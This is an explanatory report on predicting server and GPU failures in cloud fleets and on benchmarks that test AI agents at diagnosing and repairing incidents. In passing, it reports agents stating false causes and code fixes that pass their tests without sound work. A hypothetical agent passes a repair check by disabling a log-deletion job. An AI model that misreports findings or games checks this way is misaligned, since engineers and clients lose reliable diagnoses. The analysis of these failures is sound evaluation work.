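It predicts failures in two ways. The first is a set of 51 rules written by engineers. One rule flags a server whose processor reports two internal errors within 30 days. Rules are easy to understand and work well for definite signs, such as a drive that has almost no spare capacity left, but they usually trigger only shortly before the failure.

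A learned model detects weaker patterns over longer periods. It combines many small decision trees and uses more than 2,000 features, which engineers derive from over 100 measurements. Every hour it estimates each server's probability of failure and flags servers above 50%. The researchers also tried a neural network, which did 5–10% better. It compares each part with its neighbours, since disks that share the same work should perform alike.

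To train the model, the researchers labelled signals from the seven days before a failure as signs of failure. Before that, signals from servers that later failed looked much like those from healthy servers. The researchers dated each failure from the moment it affected customers, because a bad disk can crash its server well before the disk becomes unusable.

The model's warnings came a median of 2.44 days before the failure. Early warnings help because moving virtual machines takes time. Narya moved an average of 5.57 virtual machines off each server it predicted would fail, but only 3 when the warning came late.

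Levy and colleagues describe a case in which nobody acted on a warning from Narya, which had given a server a 70% chance of failing. The server crashed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline. The control system waited, tried a restart that failed, and then recreated the virtual machines on another server, 74 minutes after the crash. One of the 17 had been placed on the original server after the warning.

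### False alarms and the base rate

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures it catches. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Narya had a precision of 79.5% and a recall of 50.7%, so about one alarm in five was false and it missed about half of the failures it was meant to predict. The precision figure may be too high, because an alarm counts as correct if diagnosis later confirms the suspected fault, even if Narya emptied the server before it could fail. Some of those servers might have kept running for months.

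High precision is hard to achieve because failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 servers will fail this week, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 0.5% of the healthy ones. It raises 80 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about 14% of the servers it flags will fail. To reach 80% precision with the same recall, it could flag no more than 20 healthy servers, a false-alarm rate of 0.02%.

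How often the detector runs also matters. If the 0.5% applied to every hourly check and the errors were independent, 57% of healthy servers would set off at least one false alarm in a week. Errors on the same server tend to repeat, so the real figure would be lower, but a detector that runs hourly still needs a way to ignore brief spikes.

Whether to act on a 14% chance of failure depends on how much disruption the action causes. Suppose each server runs ten virtual machines, and a failure would take each of them offline for ten minutes. Preventing all 80 failures would avoid about 133 hours of virtual machine downtime. The least disruptive way to do this is live migration, which copies a virtual machine to another server while it keeps running. Microsoft's *Improving Azure virtual machine resiliency with predictive ML and live migration* puts the final pause at a few seconds, although some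 sensitive workloads may also slow down slightly in the minutes before it. If the pause lasts five seconds, moving all 5,800 virtual machines off the flagged servers would cause about 8 hours of downtime in total, far less than the 133 hours avoided.

If the virtual machines cannot move while running, the company has to shut each one down and restart it elsewhere, which takes two minutes. The restarts would cause 193 hours of downtime in total, so the company would do better to ignore the alarms. To break even, each restart would have to take 14% of the ten-minute outage, or about 83 seconds. With 80% precision, the break-even time would rise to eight minutes, and the two-minute restarts would be worthwhile. This calculation applies the threshold rule from the previous section to prevention and assumes that the preventive action always works.

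Apart from the downtime, sending all 580 servers for diagnosis would take about 500 healthy ones out of service, and a company with little spare capacity may be unable to do without them.

### How Narya chooses a repair

Before Narya, Azure responded to every predicted failure the same way. It blocked new virtual machines from the server, live-migrated the existing ones where possible, waited seven days for customers to delete short-lived ones, forced the rest to move, and sent the server for repair. This was too slow when a disk was failing fast and needlessly disruptive when the prediction was wrong.

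Narya chooses among several plans that engineers have defined in advance.

| Plan | What Narya does |
|---|---|
| Migrate and diagnose | Blocks new work, live-migrates what it can, later forces the rest to move, and sends the server for diagnosis |
| Migrate and reopen | Blocks new work, live-migrates what it can, and reopens the server after a set period |
| Soft restart | Blocks new work and reloads the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines; if this fails, usually migrates them |
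| Avoid | Places new work elsewhere where possible |
| No action | Leaves the server alone, as a baseline for comparison |

Narya runs a randomised experiment on live servers to find the best plan for a given kind of fault. It assigns each flagged server to one of the plans under test with equal probability. A server that is flagged again gets the same plan, because its condition is probably related to what it was the first time.

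Narya then counts how often virtual machines reboot or lose contact over the next 10 to 30 days. The count includes interruptions on the servers that received the migrated machines, because a plan might only shift interruptions to those servers. It starts when Narya chooses the plan rather than when the action begins, so it also covers failures that happen before a slow plan takes effect. Once a statistical test shows that one plan is better, Narya applies it to all servers with that fault, and it runs a new experiment if interruptions later rise.

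The experiments took a median of 29.5 days and as long as 140. Two ended without finding a clear difference. Throughout, many servers keep getting the worse plan, so Narya can also use a multi-armed bandit, a method that shifts towards the better plan as results come in. It chooses each plan with a probability equal to the chance that this plan has the lowest average cost. If a plan has led to C interruptions on N servers, Narya represents its true rate of interruptions per server by the distribution

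Gamma(1 + C, 1 + N)

with less weight on older results. Suppose two plans have each been tried on ten servers, with 20 interruptions under the first and 25 under the second. The second still has a 23% chance of being the better plan, so Narya would choose it 23% of the time. If the same rates held over 100 servers each, the chance would fall to about 1%.

Levy and colleagues recommend keeping at least 5–10% of choices for exploration, because the best plan can change. For one kind of disk timeout, taking no action seemed slightly better in early 2020, but from late March migrating and reopening was consistently better, for reasons the researchers never found.

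The researchers also misjudged some plans before trying them. When one disk-controller error appeared, 85% of servers failed within a week, most of them within hours. The researchers expected migration to help a great deal, but few virtual machines could move in time. After several months, the plan had still reduced interruptions from this fault by about 28% compared with no action, mainly because blocking new work kept customers off servers that failed repeatedly. They then tried soft restarts, which had gone well in a few offline tests, but all 51 attempts failed.

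Even a successful prediction may protect only some customers. *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation* describes a case in which Narya predicted a disk failure, blocked new work and moved nine virtual machines off the server. The server failed the following evening, and the 15 virtual machines still on it rebooted. Technicians later replaced the disk.

### The 26% reduction

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions across nine experiments by 26% compared with the old policy. The reduction would have been 35% if Narya had known the best plan for every fault from the start. Levy and colleagues quote the 26% figure alongside Narya's 15 months in production, but it covers only March. In other months of 2020, the reduction mostly ranged from 20% to 40%.

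The 26% reduction covers only interruptions from the hardware faults that Narya targets, so total interruptions fell by a smaller percentage. The old policy also acted on predictions, so the figure does not measure the benefit of predicting failures over ignoring them. It is better evidence for the value of testing repairs than for the value of the predictions themselves.

A firmware update in mid-2020 made one prediction rule out of date, and it began flagging many more servers, including healthy ones. This inflated Narya's estimated savings, because the old policy would have handled the false alarms badly, and the researchers had to correct the figure. Because rules can fail this way, Narya limits how many servers in a cluster it can close, and a separate program monitors for sudden surges in flags.

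### Learning from failures that never happen

Preventive action also makes the predictor harder to retrain. Once Narya has emptied a server, nobody can observe whether it would have failed under its original load. If the company assumes that every flagged server was failing, it trains the next model on the current model's false alarms. In the example of 100,000 servers, the new training data would contain 600 supposed failures (the 580 flagged servers and the 20 that the detector missed), of which about 500 would be healthy.

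*Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that prediction accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by about 9% after retraining, both on data from Azure and on public disk records. Over a longer sequence of retraining, the score on Azure's data fell from 78% to 57% in four weekly periods. Changes in hardware and workloads may explain part of this decline, but each model had trained on the most recent data available.

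To fix this, the researchers counted each flagged server as partly a failure and partly not during training, which raised the scores by 4 to 5 points over the best alternative. A company can also leave some flagged servers alone and see which ones fail, as in Narya's no-action groups. That produces reliable data, but customers on those servers bear the risk.

### AFPD, Narya's successor

Microsoft has since built Narya's methods into a larger system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection (AFPD), which began operating in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues describe it in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*. When AFPD flags a server, it first blocks new work and live-migrates the virtual machines that can move. It asks the owners of the others to redeploy them, which means restarting them on a different server, and may set a deadline. Once the server is empty, technicians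 receive it with a fault code, and a spare part may already be waiting. AFPD can also consider each server's circumstances when choosing an action, whereas Narya's bandit treated all servers in an experiment alike.

Ozturk and colleagues report that AFPD reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. They give no trial design, period or exact baseline, so their result is much weaker evidence than Narya's experiments. Combining the two percentages would also be a mistake, because Narya's covers only interruptions from certain hardware faults.

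The notices may be useful to managed service providers that run clients' systems on Azure. A provider can use Microsoft's predictions without building its own predictor, and can have software redeploy a virtual machine as soon as a notice arrives. But a false alarm then causes an unnecessary restart for the client, so the base-rate calculation applies to the provider too.

### Deoxys and the fallback policy

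Many servers fail without a usable warning. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that decides, after a server stops responding, whether to reboot it or redeploy its virtual machines elsewhere. A reboot is quicker if the fault was temporary or the alarm was false, but it wastes time if the hardware is broken, because the virtual machines have to move anyway.

Deoxys learned from 20,218 past incidents instead of experimenting on customers. Simply comparing the average downtime after each action would be misleading. For example, if the old policy had redeployed mainly from badly damaged servers, redeploying would look slow even when it was the better choice.

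To correct for this, Deoxys uses three models. The first predicts downtime from the server's diagnostic signals, and the second predicts which action the old policy would have chosen. The third relates the errors of the first two:

Y − Ŷ = θ(X) × (A − Â) + noise

Y is the actual downtime and Ŷ the predicted downtime. A is 1 if the old policy redeployed and 0 if it rebooted, and Â is the prediction of A. The result, θ(X), estimates how much longer a server with signals X would be down after redeploying than after rebooting. Deoxys redeploys if θ(X) is negative. The method assumes that X includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the downtime, which is plausible because the old policy was a set of rules based on those same signals.

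Deoxys also estimates a range for θ. If the predicted difference is close to zero and the range is wide, Deoxys falls back on the old policy, which happened in about 2.3% of cases. In a separate trial, the fallback left downtime about the same but reduced the interruption rate by 18.1%.

Unlike this kind of caution, another rule involves calling a human. If a server stops responding more than ten times in ten days, Deoxys redeploys its virtual machines, blocks new work and asks engineers to investigate. About 8% of cases met this condition, and in 13% of those the model had recommended a reboot. The researchers later found that more than 96% of these servers were prone to errors that a reboot would not have fixed.

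Microsoft tested Deoxys in 23 regions from February to June 2023, randomly assigning servers to Deoxys or the old policy. The trial covered 802 incidents under Deoxys and 845 under the old policy, excluding cases with a clear diagnosis or a quick recovery. With Deoxys, average downtime was 53% lower and the interruption rate 49.5% lower.

One small group of servers always rebooted, and another always redeployed. Deoxys had 24% less downtime than the group that always redeployed. Together, these figures imply that always redeploying would have cut downtime by about 38% compared with the old policy, so a simple rule could have achieved much of the gain. But the group that always redeployed had only 106 incidents, and redeploying every time requires many spare servers.

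Deoxys does not handle servers that run badly but still respond. *Orchestrating Cross-Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* describes a system that targets these partial failures and runs on millions of servers. Its designers found that monitoring the server alone can miss these faults, so the system also uses signals from virtual machines and applications. They also found that reboots and similar actions often fail to fix the problem, so humans handle most of these cases.

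### Predicting GPU failures

GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, often work together on one job, and a single faulty one can delay the rest. Moving such a job is also expensive. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Falcon, a fault predictor built for ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. Falcon trains a separate model for each kind of fault and compares each GPU with others in the same server that are running the same task. If they all heat up, the workload is probably the cause, but if only one does, it may be faulty.

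Falcon raises an alarm only after several recent readings look dangerous, then suppresses repeat alarms for a while. For one memory fault, dropping the requirement for several dangerous readings raised recall from 42% to 69% but cut precision from 61% to 29%.

The researchers tested Falcon on past records from 313 GPUs and counted an alarm as correct if the failure followed within 48 hours. The counts below are the smallest that fit the percentages they reported.

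| Fault | Failures caught | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to replace damaged memory rows | 11 of 26 | 7 | 22 hours |
| Unknown power error | 7 of 10 | 25 | 36 hours |
| High temperature | 12 of 15 | 7 | 23 hours |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 2 of 6 | 1 | 17 hours |

With so few failures, one more or one fewer could change some of these percentages considerably. ByteDance then ran a version for the first fault on more than 10,000 GPUs for a month. It tuned this version for high precision because each alarm led to moving work and testing hardware. Engineers confirmed 40 of the 50 alarms. ByteDance kept the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share of the failures those 40 were.

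Some GPU failures may give no useful warning. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied GPUs that suddenly lost their connection to the server at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. Temperature, power and other measurements often looked normal until the GPU disappeared from the monitoring data, and the missing data was the clearest sign of the fault. In one case the data went missing many hours before the centre's regular health check found the problem, so an alarm for missing measurements can speed up the response even when prediction is impossible.

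The researchers also tried to detect gradual overheating. With GPU data alone, their best detector raised an alarm an average of 20 minutes before the event, and adding data about the monitoring system increased the average to 70 minutes. But the median was only 15 minutes, and the events were unusual temperature patterns, not confirmed failures.

### Whether language models improve the predictions

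Sun and colleagues also tested ChatTime, a 7-billion-parameter model for text and numerical series, by using it to turn GPU measurements into inputs for a simple classifier. Falcon, which uses decision trees, had a higher F1 score on all four faults. ChatTime caught all six of the uncorrected-memory failures but raised 121 false alarms. The test used one model as a component, and a current agent that can run its own queries might do better.

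*KORAL* (Akewar, Madireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for solid-state drives. The system summarises 30 days of a drive's measurements, links them to findings from published research, and asks GPT-4o whether the drive will fail. On past records from Alibaba, it outperformed several conventional models, with 96% precision and 41% recall. Recall rose to 58% when the researchers added workload and environmental data, although they took the environmental readings from separate laboratory studies and matched them to the drive records.

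The 96% precision would not carry over to a normal fleet, where failures are rarer than in the test data. The reported precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 13% of the test cases were failures, while only about 1% of solid-state drives fail each year. If one drive in 1,000 were about to fail, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 14%.

A language model can also explain a warning instead of only giving a probability. But when KORAL had only the drive's measurements, the evidence supported 79% of the factual claims in its summaries and 74% of those in its recommendations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

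The cloud company DigitalOcean is developing a system that uses a language model to read servers' hardware event logs. Manufacturers word these logs differently, and the wording can change with a firmware update, so fixed text-matching rules tend to miss things. A small statistical model reads temperatures and other measurements. Together, the two models flag less than 2% of servers. Most of these then go through a closer automatic check, but those that the language model rates as critical go straight to the repair system.

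A high false-alarm rate is acceptable for the first group, because a second check takes little effort, but it is riskier for the second group. DigitalOcean has published no results on how many failures the system catches or prevents. Reading varied logs is a plausible use for language models, but there is still little evidence that they predict failures better than cheaper models.

### Smaller fleets and riskier actions

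The companies ran these trials on their own servers and often withheld the underlying numbers, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Most managed service providers also have far fewer servers to learn from. At the rates in the earlier example, a provider with 2,000 servers would have two failures and flag about 12 servers a week. If comparing two repair plans took 500 flagged servers, a fleet of 100,000 would produce enough in less than a week, but the smaller provider would need about 43 weeks, during which its hardware or firmware might change. In about a year of records, the centre in Göttingen had complete data on only five lost-connection incidents.

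The systems also had few actions to choose from, and most mistakes were recoverable. A wrong choice usually meant a reboot, a short outage or an idle server, so Narya could reasonably try different plans on live customers. A provider's agent might also change firewall rules or move a client's database to a standby copy. Mistakes there could expose or lose data, so few clients would agree to a randomized trial of such actions.

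Learning from past records, as Deoxys did, avoids that risk but requires many examples of each action in similar circumstances. Reboots and redeployments under the old policy were frequent enough to provide them. A provider that has moved a client's database to its standby copy only twice has almost nothing to learn from, and would have to rehearse on a test system instead.

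## Benchmark tests of incident diagnosis and repair

Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Some benchmarks give the agent recorded telemetry from a past failure, and researchers compare its diagnosis with the known cause. In others, researchers run a live test application, send it artificial traffic, break part of it on purpose, and let the agent investigate and sometimes act.

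In the payment incident, a recorded test could check whether the agent blames the new release. A live test could also let the agent roll the release back and measure whether response times recover. Recorded tests are easier to repeat exactly, but the agent cannot take new measurements, and nobody can see what its proposed repair would have done.

### OpenRCA scores since 2025

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a benchmark of 335 recorded failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online marketplace, with more than 68 GB of telemetry. In a typical task, the agent learns that a system failed between 9:00 and 9:30 one morning and must find the cause. For full credit, it must identify which component failed first, when, and why. In January 2025 the best entry, which ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an agent program built for the benchmark, was fully correct in 11.34% of cases.

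The best scores have roughly quadrupled since then. In early 2026, Anthropic tested its models with RCA-Agent, the benchmark's original agent program. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared RCA-Agent with general coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which write and run their own analysis code.

| Model | With OpenRCA's own agent | With a general coding agent | Tested by |
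|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | – | Microsoft |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.9% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 25.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0% | 20.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8% | 44.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 46.1% | Huang and colleagues |

Test conditions may differ between the three groups, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons across rows. The failures have been public since January 2025 and later models may have been trained on them, so some of the improvement could also come from memorisation. Anthropic calls OpenRCA "a simplified proxy" because few of its cases involve long chains of dependent services.

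Huang and colleagues' conclusion that general agents beat RCA-Agent with every model holds for their overall score, which averages results on two recorded benchmarks, OpenRCA and RCAEval. On OpenRCA alone, RCA-Agent did better than the general agents with DeepSeek-V4 and slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lost the overall comparison because it scored only 2–11% on RCAEval, which it was not designed for. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) point out in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a lead in a pooled score does not show which systems the lead holds on. A managed service provider with 40 clients therefore has reason to test an agent on each client's system.

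### Right service, wrong explanation

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's explanation as well as its final answer, because a benchmark that checks only the answer gives full marks for a lucky guess. Its 500 cases come from injected faults, so the researchers knew where each fault began and could trace its effects forward to the symptoms. They tested 11 models.

On average, the models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases and linked it to the symptoms through a verified chain of causes in 61.5%. They named exactly the right set of causes in only 20.7%. Of the answers that named a correct service, about one in five did not correctly explain how it caused the symptoms, and nearly three in four missed a cause or included a wrong one.

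An engineer who trusts a partly correct diagnosis can easily choose the wrong repair. Suppose an agent correctly identifies the payment service as faulty but attributes its rising memory use to a surge of customers, when the real cause is a memory leak in the current release. The engineer adds more machines, but they run the same release and also run out of memory. If the agent also lists a healthy service as faulty, the engineer may roll that service back and lose its latest security patch.

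The gap also affects whether the agent should escalate. If a wrong repair costs $1,000 and escalating costs $350, the agent should act only when it is at least 65% likely to be right. A company that counted correct service names would estimate 76% and let the agent act. But if the right repair depends on the mechanism, 61.5% is the better estimate, and the agent should call a human.

Coding agents have a similar problem. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in data systems, cites a study in which some of the code fixes that passed their tests came from a chaotic or unverified process. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2%, depending on the model.

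Agents can also report causes that do not exist. ORCA-bench sets 1,079 on-call tasks on a live system and gives agents access to telemetry and source code. According to Zhao and colleagues, agents reported false causes in up to 40% of cases, and access to the source code changed every measure of performance. All the tasks use one test system, so the rate of false causes could be quite different on other systems.

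### How diagnoses go wrong

An agent may reason well and still fail an OpenRCA case, because it also has to detect abnormal readings and write code that runs. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tried to test reasoning alone by giving six open-source models ready-made alerts, a map of the system, and tools that could only look up components and the connections between them. Each model had to name the faulty component, the type of fault, and the path by which it spread. In some runs the model answered in a single pass. In others it chose each lookup after seeing the last result, or wrote a plan and then followed it.

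The researchers listed 16 common reasoning failures from 48,000 runs and used a second language model to check the run records for them. Some of these failures predicted whether the final diagnosis would be correct. A company could perhaps use a similar check to decide when to escalate, since an agent's own confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

Huang and colleagues describe one such mistake. Response times in a telecom system had jumped at about 02:15, and the agent found the right period. But it identified a network-error counter as the cause because that had risen by the largest amount, although the counter was always noisy under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated environment for running a program). The processor reading had risen by much less, but from almost zero.

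One remedy is to compare each change with that measurement's normal variation. Suppose the counter usually varies by 400 errors a minute and rises by 1,000, while the processor load usually varies by one percentage point and rises by 30 points. The counter has risen by 2.5 times its normal variation and the processor load by 30 times. Riddell and colleagues prepared their alerts this way, flagging any measurement more than three standard deviations above or below its average.

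Human engineers make the same kind of mistake. At a large cloud provider that Huang and colleagues studied, an engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. After half an hour, the repair had not helped. The real cause was a container whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer noted that session counts on this system often fluctuate under load. Six days later, the engineer checked the processor readings first and quickly solved a similar incident.

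A better model does not remove these mistakes entirely. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that tested five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted the failures into 12 types. The most common types occurred in both weak and strong models, and better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

### Written procedures

A runbook, or written procedure for handling incidents, can narrow an agent's search through thousands of measurements. *Flow-of-Action* (2025) describes an agent that follows runbooks. The program matches the incident to a runbook and offers the main agent a limited set of next actions. Helper agents handle parts of the work, such as judging whether the investigation has found the cause. Zhao and colleagues report that the program located 64.01% of the faults injected into a test system, compared with 35.50% for an agent that chose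 its steps freely.

With newer models, the advantage seems to have reversed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published diagnostic agents with three simple programs. One program gave the model a summary of the evidence in a single call, another let the model write its own database queries, and the third was Codex. The researchers counted how often each method ranked a true cause first in 90 cases from eight public datasets.

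With three mid-priced models, the simple programs averaged 65–77% and the published agents averaged 16–53%. Flow-of-Action was the best of the published agents. Conventional statistical and causal methods scored 6–39%, and random guessing would score 5.5%. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex reached 87%.

One case shows how a procedure can mislead. In a test shop, the network address of the inventory service no longer led to any running copy of it, so the cart service's calls to it failed and customers saw cart errors. The inventory service reported no errors because no requests were reaching it. The clearest evidence was in the cart logs, where "connection refused" messages naming the inventory service had become far more frequent.

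All three simple programs found the cause. The model with database access, for example, searched the logs for errors, found 1,291 refused connections, and confirmed that requests to inventory had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none. Flow-of-Action chose a general procedure with no step for reading logs and wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. Two of the statistical methods missed the cause because they look for measurements that rise, and inventory's main symptom was a fall.

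The comparison was somewhat unfair to Flow-of-Action. Its developers had not released their code, so Bi and colleagues rebuilt the program from the paper and wrote their own procedures. In the original tests, the alert stated the type of fault, which helped the program choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed part of the answer. The agents also differed in other ways, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the fixed steps. Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures to the model as optional guidance. This seems sensible, because the model could then read the logs when a procedure leaves them out.

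Knowledge of a particular system still helps. Huang and colleagues built a layer around general agents. The layer compares successful and failed investigations, turns the differences into proposed rules, and tests each rule before adopting it. Average accuracy across four models rose from 36% to 59%. The method needs past incidents with known causes from the same system, so a provider could use it for a long-standing client but not for a new one.

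Bi and colleagues report much higher scores than those on OpenRCA, but their task was easier. The agents had to pick the right component from a list and did not have to say when or why the fault occurred. The researchers also screened 542 public cases for problems such as contradictory labels and missing data, and more than a third failed. Some of the errors that other studies attribute to agents may therefore come from bad test cases.

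The researchers also ran some tests three times, and the weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, gave inconsistent results. With it, Codex ranked a true cause first in 62% of cases on one run and 76% on another. About a third of the cases came out right on some runs and wrong on others, compared with only 7–8% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Letting a model reason more raised accuracy by 2–4 percentage points but took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

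GPT-6.1 Sol with database access answered in 45 seconds and was right 85.6% of the time. Even the most accurate setup cost about 26 cents per case, compared with $50 for a call to an engineer, so a company can easily afford to have an agent investigate every serious alert. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the most expensive models, such as Anthropic's Fable, which may do better still.

### Tests that include repair

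AIOpsLab runs live applications and scores agents at four stages, from detecting a fault to repairing it. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark mostly lists agents built on GPT-4, so its scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

| Agent (all with GPT-4) | Detection | Localisation | Diagnosis | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent | 100% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| FLASH | 100% | 46% | 36% | 55% |
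| ReAct | 77% | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-4 with a command line | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% |

All four agents scored 33 to 45 percentage points lower on mitigation than on detection. FLASH had the widest gap but still repaired a larger share of faults than it diagnosed. This is possible because an action such as a restart can restore a service even when the agent is wrong about the cause. The result could also be due to chance, since the ReAct and FLASH percentages are consistent with 11 or 13 tasks per stage, where a single task would change a score by eight or nine points.

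IBM's ITBench covers incidents, cloud spending and compliance. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, adapted the incident tasks for newer models. In its 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Longer investigations were not more accurate, which is consistent with Bi and colleagues' findings on longer reasoning. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

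### STRATUS and its guarantee

An agent that repairs about half of all faults on its first attempt needs a safe way to handle failed repairs. STRATUS, a 2025 system, undoes repairs that do not work. It is one of the two systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit that have autonomous authority, and its developers tested it on live benchmarks.

In STRATUS, most agents can only read telemetry, while a separate repair agent can change the system. A diagnostic agent that makes a mistake therefore cannot damage the system directly, though it can still mislead the repair agent.

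The repair agent groups its changes into a transaction, a database term for a set of changes that either all take effect or all get undone. Suppose it responds to the payment incident by raising the service's memory limit and sending more traffic to two of the machines. If response times get worse, STRATUS reverses both changes, so the next attempt, perhaps a rollback of the release, starts from the original fault without the two failed repairs.

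Repeated attempts are more worthwhile when an agent can undo failed repairs. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, three attempts would succeed 78% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent with the wrong diagnosis tends to try several versions of the same wrong repair. Customers also have to wait through every attempt.

The developers call their guarantee Transactional Non-Regression. If S is a measure of how badly the system is doing, every finished transaction should satisfy

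S(after) ≤ S(before)

This guarantee is modest, since an agent that did nothing would also meet it. It also depends on three assumptions, which Zhao and colleagues call writer exclusivity, faithful undo and bounded risk.

Writer exclusivity means that only one agent changes the system at a time. If an engineer edits the payment service's settings while STRATUS is repairing it, undoing the repair might erase the engineer's change or leave a mixture that nobody has tested. Other software can cause the same problem. Kubernetes, for example, constantly moves programs between machines and adjusts how many copies run. During a repair, a provider would have to pause such tools or queue their changes, and keep the client's staff from making changes.

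Faithful undo means that reversing a change restores the earlier state. This is realistic for a change to a traffic setting or a memory limit. But if a repair deletes a queue of unprocessed orders, recreating the queue does not bring the orders back. A database failover may be just as hard to reverse once customers have placed new orders on the standby copy. The guarantee therefore covers only actions with a reliable undo, which the riskiest repairs often lack.

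Bounded risk means that a repair can do only limited harm before the system checks it and, if necessary, undoes it. A repair could meet this condition if it slows one machine for a minute, but not if it sends customers' data to the wrong address. The check also has to detect the harm. If an agent frees up processor time by turning off a job that deletes old logs, response times improve and the repair passes, but the disk fills up overnight, after the transaction has ended.

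Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has measured the guarantee in production. The live benchmarks are still useful evidence that an agent can try a repair, recognise failure and recover, but they give little indication of how often the three assumptions would hold on a client's system.

### How test faults differ from real ones

Researchers usually inject one fault at a time, abruptly, into a healthy system. Zhao and colleagues point out that real incidents can also develop gradually, have several interacting causes, or begin at an outside company. For example, a client's website might be slow because of both a new release and a fault at the cloud company, whose internal telemetry the IT provider's agent cannot see.

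Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults, and 87 of their 90 cases have a single labelled cause. They also excluded cases in which the system was already behaving abnormally before the fault, which was their most common reason for rejection. These exclusions make scoring fairer, but a client's system often already has a minor problem when a serious one begins.

Injected faults can also be too obvious. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that simple rules matched or beat leading methods on four widely used benchmarks. But a reconstruction of such a rule-based method scored only 33% on Bi and colleagues' cases, so easy cases alone do not explain the success of current agents there.

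*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of artificial faults by using incident reports that Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub published about their own failures. The model reads a description of an incident and writes the cause and the mitigation in its own words. Because engineers wrote the reports after solving the incidents, a summary may reveal the answer, for instance by mentioning a faulty configuration change. The researchers removed such sentences and kept only what engineers knew when they first reported the incident.

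Two people independently read each full report and labelled the parts that described the summary, cause and mitigation. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.9 for the Microsoft and Google reports but only 0.63–0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian.

CloudIR-Bench gives the model text but no telemetry, so it tests the model's advice rather than its ability to investigate. The benchmark also relies on public reports, and companies choose which incidents to describe in public. Amazon's cloud division had published only 17 reports, too few for the researchers to include. The thousands of small faults that a provider handles each year rarely lead to a public report.

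### No credit for escalating

Bi and colleagues score an unanswered case as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. This rule is common in benchmarks and reasonable for comparing diagnostic skill, but it can favour an agent less suited to live operations.

Suppose one agent answers all 100 incidents in a benchmark and gets 75 right. Another escalates 20 to engineers and gets 72 of the other 80 right. The first agent scores higher, 75 to 72. But if a wrong repair costs $500 and an escalation costs $50, the first agent's 25 errors cost $12,500, while the second agent's eight errors and 20 escalations cost $5,000, assuming the engineers get those 20 right.

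Benchmarks also tend to leave out incidents in which escalating would be the only right answer. Bi and colleagues rejected 56 cases because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. An on-call agent cannot reject such incidents, so it has to recognise that the evidence is missing. A benchmark could test this by keeping those cases and giving credit to agents that report the missing evidence. HiL-Bench scores agents on asking humans for missing facts, but its tasks come from programming and databases.

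Zhao and colleagues propose adding incidents whose true cause is not among the listed candidates, and incidents where several causes fit the evidence equally well. They would give an agent credit for identifying the measurement it lacks and choosing a safe next step, and would penalise an unjustified attempt to change the system more than an unnecessary query.

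## What operators report from agents in live service

A benchmark cannot show how an agent will perform on a client's own system, where faults overlap and some telemetry is missing. Several companies now run agents on live services and have published results. Most measured how quickly the agent produced a diagnosis, but few measured whether the service recovered sooner, which matters more to customers.

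### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems, only two of which made changes on their own. They graded the evidence for each system by how close its test came to live operation, not by how capable the system was.

| Grade | Kind of test | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a proposal | The design is feasible | Left out of the audit |
| E1 | Benchmark, including injected faults | Which method is more accurate on the same cases | STRATUS |
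| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed offline | Accuracy on realistic incidents, with the benefit of hindsight | Advice on more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
| E3 | Deployment or user study | People use the system | RCAgent, in an Alibaba Cloud workflow |
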